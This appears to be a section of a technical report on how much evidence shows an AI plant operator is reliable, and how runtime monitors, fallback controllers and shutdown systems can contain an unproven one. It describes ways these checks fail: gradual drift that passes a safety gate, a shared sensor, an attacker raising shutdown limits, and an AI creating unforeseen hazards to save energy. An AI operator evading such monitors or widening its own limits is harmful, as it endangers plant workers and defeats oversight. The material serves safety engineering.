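In some emergencies, people can't take back control fast enough, however much training or staffing they have. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Zon and Roelen doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck write that during take-off and landing, an incapacitated pilot has to be detected almost instantly. Some plant hazards are just as fast, such as a runaway reaction that goes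 from alarm to rupture in under a minute. A company may still want an operator watching, and the law may require one, but the company shouldn't count that person as protection against hazards that develop too fast for them to stop.

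## How much evidence would show that an AI operator is reliable enough?

When a hazard develops too fast for people to step in, the plant's safety depends on the AI operator making the right decisions. A company could test the AI by running it for a long time and counting its dangerous mistakes, but an AI reliable enough to trust would make them so rarely that the test could take decades.

### Three divided by the failure rate

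Suppose an AI operator makes dangerous mistakes at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, each independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-rT}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the company needs a clean run so long that an AI with a rate of $r$ or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

$$e^{-rT}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

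Showing that an AI operator meets a target of one mistake in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years at one plant. A target of one mistake in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

If the AI makes one mistake during the test, the company can still reach its target, but it needs more test hours. The chance of at most one mistake is $e^{-rT}(1+rT)$, which falls to 5% when $T\approx4.7/r$, so the test takes 54 years instead of 34. Engineers must also leave the AI unchanged after the mistake, because otherwise they would be testing a different system.

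The test also fails many AIs that meet the target. An AI whose true mistake rate is half the target has only a 22% chance ($e^{-1.5}$) of completing the 300,000 hours without a mistake.

The AI at Yokkaichi has controlled its two valves for about three years, or 26,000 hours. Even if it made no dangerous mistakes in that time, the record would support only the claim that it makes fewer than one a year.

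Hours may also be the wrong thing to count, because most pass without an upset. The equivalent rule for upsets is about $3/p$ of them with none mishandled, where $p$ is the highest acceptable chance of mishandling one. Showing that the AI mishandles fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 upsets, or 25 years at a plant that has one a month.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

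They also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to predict future reliability. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

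Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

For $t=t_0$ this is one half. After 34 clean years, the observer should give only even odds on the next 34.

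A target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An AI operator may not need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that where people often fail at a job, as they say surgeons do at some tasks, even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. At the gas vessel, one rough estimate had the human operator failing one time in five, so the AI could do better than that while still falling far short of the airliner target.

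Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their 1993 paper had not set one in 10,000 or 100,000 as the lowest failure probability anyone could ever demonstrate. Some later writers had read it that way. How low a failure probability a company can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing it can afford.

### Three ways to need fewer hours

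A company can collect evidence faster by pooling operating hours across plants. If 100 plants run the same AI, they collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. Pooling assumes that the plants are alike in whatever makes the AI fail, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Suppose the AI never fails at 99 of the plants but fails on average once every 10,000 hours at the last one, which has an unusual layout. There is a 74% chance that all 100 plants get through the 125 days without a failure. If they do, the company would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours, although the last plant's rate is ten times that limit. The 125 days might also all fall in summer, so that the AI never had to deal with a frozen pipe.

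Evidence from before the test, such as the AI's design, its simulator results and the record of similar systems, can also help. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to use an expert's belief about a failure probability when the expert is uncertain of it. A conservative calculation combines what the expert is willing to state with worst-case assumptions about everything else.

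An expert might be 90% confident that the AI mishandles at most one upset in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% chance that the AI fails every time, so the chance that it mishandles the next upset is about 10%. After 300 upsets without a failure, an AI that always fails is ruled out, and this worst-case chance falls to about 0.11%. It can never fall below 0.1%, however long the test goes on, because the expert's original belief allows for a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000.

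That is a big improvement for 300 upsets, but most of it depends on the expert's 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all of its $n$ earlier projects. Someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding again at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2},$$

which reaches 90% after eight projects. For the expert's claim, "success" would mean an AI operator that mishandles at most one upset in 1,000, and confirming that for each of the eight by testing alone would take about 3,000 upsets. Nobody has a record like that for AI operators, so the 90% would have to come from somewhere else, and the company should be able to say where.

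The third approach counts precursors, events that are more common than accidents and sometimes lead to them. At the vessel, the accident rate could be written as

$$r_{\text{accident}}=r_{\text{alarm}}\times q,$$

where $q$ is the share of high-pressure alarms that end in an accident. Suppose the human crew has 40 alarms a year and one in 40,000 ends in an accident, which makes 0.001 accidents a year. The AI has only 20 alarms a year, a difference that a year or two of records would show fairly clearly. This halves the accident rate if $q$ stays the same. But if the AI prevents the mild excursions and not the steep ones, $q$ might rise to one in 10,000, and the vessel would have twice as many accidents with half as many alarms.

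A plant can check part of this by also counting how many alarms lead to demands on the safety shutdown system. The last step, from a demand to an accident, is too rare to measure at one plant.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has enough experience to compare its software with people directly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

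| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With numbers like these, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The record is still too short to compare deaths separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it did better.

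The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the areas where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

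The benchmark also varies a lot between cities. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but human drivers had rates of 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo's rate was 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix, mainly because the human rates differ.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides some independent support. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the study covered 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's result is much worse than in Waymo's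 injury figures, where it did best. The two comparisons cover different kinds of crash and different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies over which crashes are reportable may also contribute to the difference.

Critics say the average human driver is too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an argument that, because the benchmark includes distracted drivers and old cars, the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and understate unusual failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds two limits of the IIHS study. It includes no freeway driving, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and driverless cars often travel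 empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure.

Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on today's roads, which include bad drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers alone, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. I think Koopman's objection is the more important one for plants, because an average can improve while a rare and severe kind of failure gets worse.

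Waymo's figures also give a rough check on how well precursors predict serious accidents. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The two categories use different data, so the gap may not be exact. Waymo's crashes were milder than the human rate would predict, but an AI's failures in a plant could as easily be more severe than its precursors would predict.

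### Why plants can't easily copy it

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo). If its cars average 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours a week, so the fleet needs a week and a half to collect the 300,000 hours that would take one plant 34 years.

Self-driving cars also resemble one another far more than refineries do. Two refineries may have different crude oil, equipment and control systems, and an AI would have to learn much about each one separately. Most plants also lack a human benchmark, because upsets that a crew handles well produce no equivalent of the police reports on road crashes. Where a benchmark exists, it should be harder to beat than the one for driving, because companies select and train their operators, while almost anyone with a licence can drive on public roads.

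Waymo could learn from failures because most of them were small. Its cars were in about 183 injury crashes while it built up its safety record. Few people would accept an AI plant operator that had to have that many injury accidents, or one large explosion, before anyone knew how safe it was.

### What an update does to the record

A failure-free record is evidence only about the version of the AI that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. They see no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble.

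This is a serious problem for LLM agents because suppliers replace models often. If a plant gets a new model every six months, each version runs for about 4,400 hours. At best, a single plant could show that the AI makes less than one dangerous mistake every two months. A hundred plants together could show after four months that it meets the target of one in 100,000 hours, but they would replace the model two months later.

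In ordinary software, engineers can often confine a change to one part and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, including those it handled well. Changing an LLM agent's instructions or tools can also affect decisions that seem unrelated. Freezing the AI does not fully solve the problem, because its test record also depends on the plant. If the company installs a bigger compressor, the vessel's pressure will rise faster than it did during the test.

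Some of the old evidence may survive if engineers run both versions on the same situations. Where they choose the same action, the new version fails only if the old one did, so

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d,$$

where $d$ is the share of situations in which the two choose differently. If they agree in 30,000 representative situations, $d$ is probably below one in 10,000. Nobody has to decide which action was right, so the comparison is cheap. But companies usually update an AI because they want it to act differently somewhere, and experts would have to examine each of those differences. An LLM agent may also disagree with itself when it sees the same situation twice.

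Waymo faces this problem too, since it presumably drove its 271 million miles with many versions of its software. It uses a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to decide whether each new release is ready, and treats the crash figures as a check afterwards. The long record is therefore evidence about both the software and how well Waymo chooses and tests releases. The supplier of a plant's AI operator could build a similar record, but only if it published the failures of earlier versions.

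### Simulated upsets

Simulation can provide far more upsets than a real plant. Butler and Finelli exempted slow systems that engineers can test quickly from their argument. If a system made one decision a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers would need only 16 days of testing to show even the one-in-a-billion reliability. The paper left such systems out because they don't usually count as real-time. But an AI operator that handles occasional upsets is much closer to this exception than an aircraft's flight controls, which process about ten or more inputs a second.

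The LLM agents in *From Detection to Action* averaged up to 52 seconds per run. At that speed, one computer could run 30,000 simulated upsets in 18 days. If the agent handled all of them, its failure rate in the simulator would be below one in 10,000 by the zero-failure rule.

The rate in the plant could be much higher. Let $c$ be the share of real upsets that the simulator represents accurately. The AI's overall chance of mishandling an upset is

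$$p=c\,p_{\text{in}}+(1-c)\,p_{\text{out}},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is its failure rate on those upsets and $p_{\text{out}}$ its rate on the rest. If the simulator represents 99% of upsets and the AI mishandles one in five of the others, it will fail at least one time in 500, however many simulated upsets it has handled. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point in their 2011 article. Cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment, and the program that marks the answers, can be trusted.

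Project Bluebird's researchers have tried to answer that kind of doubt for their digital twin of the airspace above London. Agents can practise in the twin at up to 200 times real speed in the simplest scenarios. The researchers set out a safety case for the twin's accuracy, separate from the exam that the project's agents failed. The safety case starts with the claim that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing, and divides this into narrower claims about each common type of aircraft and phase of flight. Each narrower claim has its own evidence and assumptions, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole argument.

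*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* claims that simulated Boeing 737-800s vary in their descents as much as real ones do. It compares simulated descents with real flights that were not used to train the model. The share of aircraft that had finished descending after a given time differed between the simulated and real flights by at most 15.8 percentage points. The paper describes such gaps as difficult to interpret, and no regulator has yet said how small they must be.

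Over one week of traffic, the twin's best single predictions of each aircraft's rate of descent were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, an error 44% lower than that of the standard industry model. This improvement doesn't show that the twin is accurate enough to certify an agent, because an error of that size lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height, and 1,000 feet is the whole vertical separation that controllers must keep.

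The team also replayed trainees' instructions from 31 practice exercises in its own simulator and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds with those in the training college's simulator. Instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error was well below both limits in every exercise, though an average over all aircraft could hide a large error in the one pair in conflict. The result is good evidence that agents face the same exercises as trainees, but it doesn't show how well the simulator matches real traffic, because the comparison was with another simulator.

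The researchers left radio failures and aircraft straying into the airspace to future work, so the twin's accuracy is least certain for the events that would test an agent hardest. They also checked the twin without an agent in control. An agent that learned in the twin might rely on its errors, for example by expecting aircraft to climb a little faster than they do, and would then score well in the twin with a habit that would be dangerous in real airspace.

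A refinery could copy the replay method by feeding a year of recorded valve movements into its simulator and comparing the simulated pressures with the recorded ones. This would show how accurate the simulator is for the upsets that occurred that year. If no inlet valve stuck during the year, the simulator's predictions for a stuck valve would still depend on the engineers' equations alone.

### Shadow mode

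Running the AI in shadow mode avoids some of these doubts because the situations are real. It is particularly good at exposing data problems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the case study of an imagined live trial, notes that the agent learned from clean and complete information, whereas real radar data can be late, noisy or missing. The agent's advice could therefore become unreliable without any obvious sign to the agent or the controller. Shadow mode can reveal this before anyone acts on the advice.

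Testing an AI without sending its commands to the plant doesn't make rare faults happen any sooner. If an inlet valve sticks once in ten years, the plant will probably wait years to see what the AI would have done about it. Even then, nobody will see what effect the AI's commands would have had.

Agreement with the operators is also an imperfect measure. Suppose the AI and the crew choose the same action in 990 of 1,000 decisions. The crew may have been wrong in some of the other ten, so those need review, preferably by experts who don't know which choice was the AI's. The AI and the crew may also have made the same mistake in some of the 990. If most of the decisions were easy, 99% agreement may mean very little, so the plant should report the figure for upsets separately.

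In the case study's trial, the agent goes a step beyond shadow mode and recommends instructions to a controller, who can accept, change or reject them. The agent's trained network stays frozen so all the evidence concerns one version, and the team records every recommendation and response. The acceptance rate could still mislead, because controllers who come to trust the agent may accept advice they would once have questioned. According to the case study, the trial's overseers would also have no precedent for deciding when to continue or stop. A plant in the same position could at least write down, before the trial starts, how many unacceptable recommendations would end it.

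## Can separate safety systems make up for an unproven AI operator?

A company that can't wait decades for evidence about its AI operator could limit the harm the AI can do. It would let the AI act freely inside an operating envelope, the range of conditions engineers designed and tested it for. At the edge of the envelope, a simpler system would block the AI's actions or take over, and the engineers would mainly have to prove that this simpler system works. The Fadhili gas plant has a basic version of this, since its interlocks reportedly stayed in service around the AI agents. The approach can greatly reduce what a company has to prove about its AI, but the company will always have to prove something about it.

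### Monitor, boundary and fallback

Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known design is Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a software design for process control. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, where a complex controller runs alongside one based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. This keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's envelope.

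At the gas vessel, the AI would normally set the outlet valve and the compressor. A monitor made of ordinary code would compare the pressure with a boundary. If the pressure reached that boundary, a switch would disconnect the AI and connect a fallback controller, which might only slow the compressor to its minimum speed.

This protection doesn't depend on how the AI works, so engineers needn't verify it again each time the main controller changes (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). That would help greatly with LLM agents, whose suppliers replace the models so often. But Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

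The boundary has to be well inside the real limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but the brakes can no longer save it. For the vessel, the switch to the fallback must come at or below

$$P_{\text{switch}}=P_{\text{limit}}-r_{\max}\,t_{\text{recover}}-m,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the fastest rise in pressure that engineers consider possible, $t_{\text{recover}}$ the time the fallback needs to stop it, and $m$ an allowance for sensor error. With a limit of 12 bar, a rise of 0.5 bar a minute, a recovery time of 1.5 minutes and an allowance of 0.15 bar, the switch comes at 11.1 bar. If the company installs a bigger compressor that doubles the possible rise, the boundary drops to 10.35 bar, and the AI has hardly any room above the normal 10.

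A company that wants to give its AI more freedom may therefore do better to improve the fallback than the AI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) makes a similar point about Simplex, where the main controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the backup.

The fallback must also still be able to affect the plant when it takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) pairs a reinforcement-learning controller with a conventional backup, and sets the switching threshold below the point where the backup would reach its maximum output. A fallback that worked by opening the vessel's outlet valve would be useless if the AI had already opened it fully. The monitor should therefore check the valve's position as well as the pressure.

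In a unit with dozens of interacting variables, engineers may be unable to calculate the safety boundary in advance, but the monitor can run a simulation instead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that simulates the plant under the main controller's command for one control interval and under the safety controller from then on. If the plant would stay safe, the command goes through. The check depends on the simulation being accurate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they go.

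Someone also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI resumes control as soon as the pressure falls below the boundary, control may switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback and wear out the valves. Keeping the fallback in control until a person has found the cause seems safer, since the AI may well reach the boundary again.

This arrangement fails if the monitor or the fallback stops working. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Engineers therefore usually make the monitor and fallback simple enough to verify. Using a second neural network as the monitor would largely defeat the purpose, because they would then have to prove that network reliable.

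### Checking what an LLM agent proposes

An LLM agent sends commands rarely enough for software to check each one before it reaches the plant. In the 2026 tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the software sends a rejected command back to the LLM with the reason. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

A rule-based check can confirm almost instantly that a pump exists and that the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one. But it would accept a new temperature setting that the plant can't reach because its cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation would catch this by copying the plant's current state and running it forward with the new setting. The simulation takes longer, so the LLM gets fewer attempts.

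Vyas and colleagues think the design suits decisions that can wait for tens of seconds. It is too slow where the plant must react within milliseconds, and they advise against it where a table of rules already covers the faults. They expect most of the work to be collecting the plant's diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits in a database, which people then have to review. The LLM and the validator both draw on this database, so if it omits a pipe, the LLM may propose a dangerous route and the validator may approve it. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) also lists dependence on precise digital models as a limitation, along with a continued need for people in safety-critical conditions.

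In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a way to check an LLM's decisions on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the LLM proposed purity targets for the column's two products. The check then ran a copy of the column 30 minutes ahead with those targets. If the copy broke any of nine limits, the check kept the last targets it had accepted.

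It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced a harmful target with the correct one. In 221 it replaced the correct target with the same target, which changed nothing. In the other 51 it ended the run because it had not yet accepted a target to fall back on.

The check was weakest against gradual drift. In some runs a disturbance changed the purity, and the LLM treated the changed value as its new target and kept following it. The check accepted the early steps because each looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. It eventually stopped the drift and cut the error in the worst runs to about a fifteenth. But by then the last accepted target had drifted too, and none of the runs Rosenthal examined returned to the correct purity within the hour. Adding one instruction to the LLM's prompt worked better, reducing the number of runs with drift from six of ten to none in one set of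 conditions.

This is a single-author preprint about one simulated column, and its main results come from one LLM. The check also made its predictions with the same equations that governed the simulation, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real plant.

The LLM was suited to only some of the column's control tasks. Without the safety check, its near-worst error was about a third of a conventional controller's when it had to bring the column to target from an unusual starting point, but about ten times the conventional controller's when it had to hold the target against disturbances. A company shouldn't use a safety check to justify giving an AI a job that conventional control does better.

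### How many demands the AI causes

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layer of protection analysis. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives the formula, which multiplies the frequency of the initial event by each layer's chance of failing when it is needed. With a single layer, the shutdown system, this is

$$r=D\,p,$$

where $r$ is the number of accidents a year, $D$ the number of demands a year and $p$ the chance that the shutdown system fails on a demand.

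Suppose the vessel has 0.1 demands a year, which is the typical failure rate for a control loop in slides from Purdue University. If the shutdown system fails once in 100 demands, and we leave out the relief valve, the vessel has 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. If an AI operator then takes over and causes one demand a year, the accident rate rises tenfold to 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before.

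A good shutdown system therefore makes an AI much easier to test, though it doesn't make a careless AI acceptable. By the rule of three, a company would need 3,000 years without an accident to show directly that its accident rate is below 0.001 a year. If it already knows that the shutdown system fails at most once in 100 demands, it only has to show that there are fewer than 0.1 demands a year. That takes 30 years without a demand at one plant, or about four months at 100 similar plants. Demands also reveal weaknesses in the AI with much less harm than accidents do.

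This multiplication works only when demands on the safety system are infrequent. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a safety system as working in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, so an AI that causes one demand a year is at that limit. If demands were more frequent, the shutdown system would probably be needed before the next inspection could find a hidden fault in it. Engineers then have to use the system's failure rate per hour instead.

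The demands may also become harder to meet. The one-in-100 figure applies to the upsets that engineers designed the system for, such as a stuck inlet valve. If the AI increased the feed and closed the outlet at the same time, the pressure might rise too fast for the shut-off valve. The plant should count the demands and record how fast the pressure was rising at each one.

Replacing the human operator with an AI can also remove a layer of protection. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* gives a typical failure rate of one in ten for an operator's response to an alarm. But a protection layer has to be independent of whatever caused the upset. If the AI causes high pressure, the company can't also count on the AI's response to the alarm to reduce the risk tenfold.

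### When one fault defeats both systems

The formula also assumes that the shutdown system fails independently of whatever caused the demand. Suppose the company saves money by connecting the AI and the shutdown system to the same pressure sensor. In 5% of the original demands, the sensor reads low. The AI lets the pressure rise because it looks normal, and the shutdown system fails to act for the same reason. If $s$ is the share of such demands,

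$$r=D\,[\,s+(1-s)\,p\,]=0.1\times(0.05+0.95\times0.01)\approx0.006.$$

| Vessel | Demands a year | Shutdown system fails in | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1% of demands | 0.001 |
| AI causes more demands | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Shared sensor | 0.1 | 6% | 0.006 |
| Both | 1 | 6% | 0.06 |

Making the rest of the shutdown system ten times as reliable would only reduce the shared-sensor figure from 0.0060 to 0.0051. Giving the shutdown system its own sensor would bring the figure back to about 0.001, as long as the two sensors don't fail together. They could fail together if a technician calibrates both wrongly, or if both connect to the vessel through the same narrow pipe and it blocks.

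Using different kinds of protection helps more than using several copies of the same kind. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies remain vulnerable to shared faults, which are common in components that use machine learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise warns that a safety filter checking an AI's actions can repeat the AI's mistake if both receive the same corrupted data. The vessel's relief valve works by a spring, so a false sensor reading can't affect it. If the valve fails one time in 100, it cuts the 0.006 to 0.00006, provided the staff haven't disabled it.

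An attacker could defeat both the control system and the safety system. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that the two no longer count as independent once engineers consider cyber attacks. Someone who took over an AI operator could raise the pressure and, if the AI had access to the shutdown system's settings, also raise the limit that triggers a shutdown. The AI shouldn't have a network route to those settings, even one meant only for maintenance.

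### Hazards nobody listed

A high-pressure shutdown protects only against high pressure. Suppose the AI found that it could save energy by running a pipe so cold that the steel became brittle. If nobody had foreseen this, the safety system would have no minimum temperature for the pipe, and the pressure would look normal until the pipe cracked.

The protection is certain to fail against a hazard like this. If the AI creates one every 200 years, that adds 0.005 accidents a year, five times the vessel's original rate. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the related point that a filter can't deal with a hazard it can't observe. Conventional automation can also create hazards that the protection misses, but an AI that tries unusual combinations of settings is more likely to do so.

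A company could restrict the AI to combinations of temperature, pressure and flow at which people have run the plant for years. This would avoid many unknown hazards, though not slow ones such as unexpected corrosion. The company would also give up any savings that depend on unusual settings.

The protection can also cause problems. For example, closing the vessel's feed valve may raise the pressure upstream. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict in aircraft, where a manoeuvre to avoid the ground could lead into forbidden airspace. Engineers have to check each protective action against the limits of all the connected equipment.

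### Processes that can't simply stop

The vessel is fairly safe once its feed stops, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so cooling must continue. Aircraft in flight can't stop at all. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that methods with a backup controller require a state from which the system can still recover and a controller that can recover it.

A safe fallback can involve continued movement, such as aircraft flying in circles or spacecraft in safe orbits, two examples from Hobbs and colleagues. The main controller may then do anything that still allows the system to reach such a fallback. Trainee air traffic controllers at NATS follow a similar rule that aircraft must stay apart even without further instructions. Software could check an AI controller's instructions against that rule.

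But circling aircraft burn fuel, so the fallback is safe only for a limited time. If that time is 40 minutes, the company still needs people who can take over within 40 minutes and control the traffic without the AI. It could build a fallback that works for days, but this would have to cope with new traffic, bad weather and equipment faults, so verifying it might be nearly as hard as verifying the AI.

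### The cost of needless shutdowns

A very cautious monitor can also make a plant more dangerous. An agent that proposes an action every five minutes makes about 105,000 proposals a year. If the monitor wrongly rejects one in 10,000 and each rejection shuts down the plant, the plant will have ten or eleven needless shutdowns a year. If each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident, these shutdowns will cause about 0.002 accidents a year, twice the vessel's original rate.

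In Rosenthal's test, 534 of the 590 blocks happened because the purity target was exactly on a safety limit and the conventional controller settled less than a tenth of a percentage point above it. In one set of conditions, the check rejected the normal target at the start of all 50 runs, so the column never ran. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit but hasn't tested this.

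Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected that pilots would turn off the F-16's ground collision system after a single false recovery. Plant managers could instead raise the monitor's thresholds until it stops intervening, which would be less obvious. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that this can hide declining safety.

It would be better if most interventions caused little disruption. The monitor could first block the command and keep the last accepted setting, then return the vessel to its ordinary control loops, and shut it down only if the pressure kept rising. A false alarm would then usually lead to a few minutes of slightly worse control. The first step needs a time limit because, if the inlet valve has stuck open, the pressure may keep rising while the monitor holds the old setting.

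## What do laws and safety standards allow?

Process plants are fairly free to let an AI run the process as long as the AI stays outside the safety shutdown system, because the strictest rules apply to that system. Nuclear and aviation companies have less freedom because their rules also require licensed people. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general ban on AI operators, but several of the rules that would govern them are still drafts.

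### Integrity levels for process plants

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover safety shutdown systems. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. They aren't laws, but regulators generally treat them as good practice, so a company that ignored them would have to justify that decision after an accident.

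Both standards give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail:

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand, with at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures, with more frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
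| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose the owner of the gas vessel will accept one accident in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year. With $D$ demands a year, the shutdown system's chance of failing on a demand must satisfy

$$p\le\frac{0.0002}{D}.$$

At 0.1 demands a year, $p$ can be at most 0.002, which is level 2. If an AI operator causes one demand a year, $p$ can be at most 0.0002, which is level 3. The owner would probably have to pay for extra sensors and valves and more frequent testing, even though the AI isn't part of the shutdown system.

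Failure rates suit hardware because parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error has the same effect every time the same conditions occur. The standards therefore control software mainly through how engineers develop it. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, and test the software at every stage. Higher levels call for stricter methods.

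This process works poorly for learned components. If the requirement is to close the feed valve at 12 bar, an inspector can find the line of ordinary code that does it. A neural network trained to do the same job may have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to the 12 bar limit. Retraining can change all of them, so the tracing and much of the testing would have to start again.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A developer may still use it, but should justify the choice and get the safety assessor to agree.

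IEC 61511 is less strict about an AI operator that works through the ordinary control system, but it limits how much a company can rely on one. Unless engineers have built the control system to the standard's requirements for safety systems, they may not assume that it has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 0.09 a year) or that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten. These limits apply however good the AI's record is, so a company gains nothing in its risk calculation by proving that the AI does better. Proving even a rate of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours would take 34 years at a single plant.

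IEC 61511 permits an AI operator outside the shutdown system, mostly because it doesn't address the possibility, and makes it very hard to justify putting one inside. The main laws on chemical accidents, such as the US process safety management rule and the EU's Seveso III Directive, don't mention AI either. The US rule does require companies to assess changes to technology and procedures before making them, and handing control to an AI would surely count as such a change.

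### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is meant to connect AI with these older standards. It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function protects it, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An AI operator at the vessel, with a separate shutdown system, would belong to the second group.

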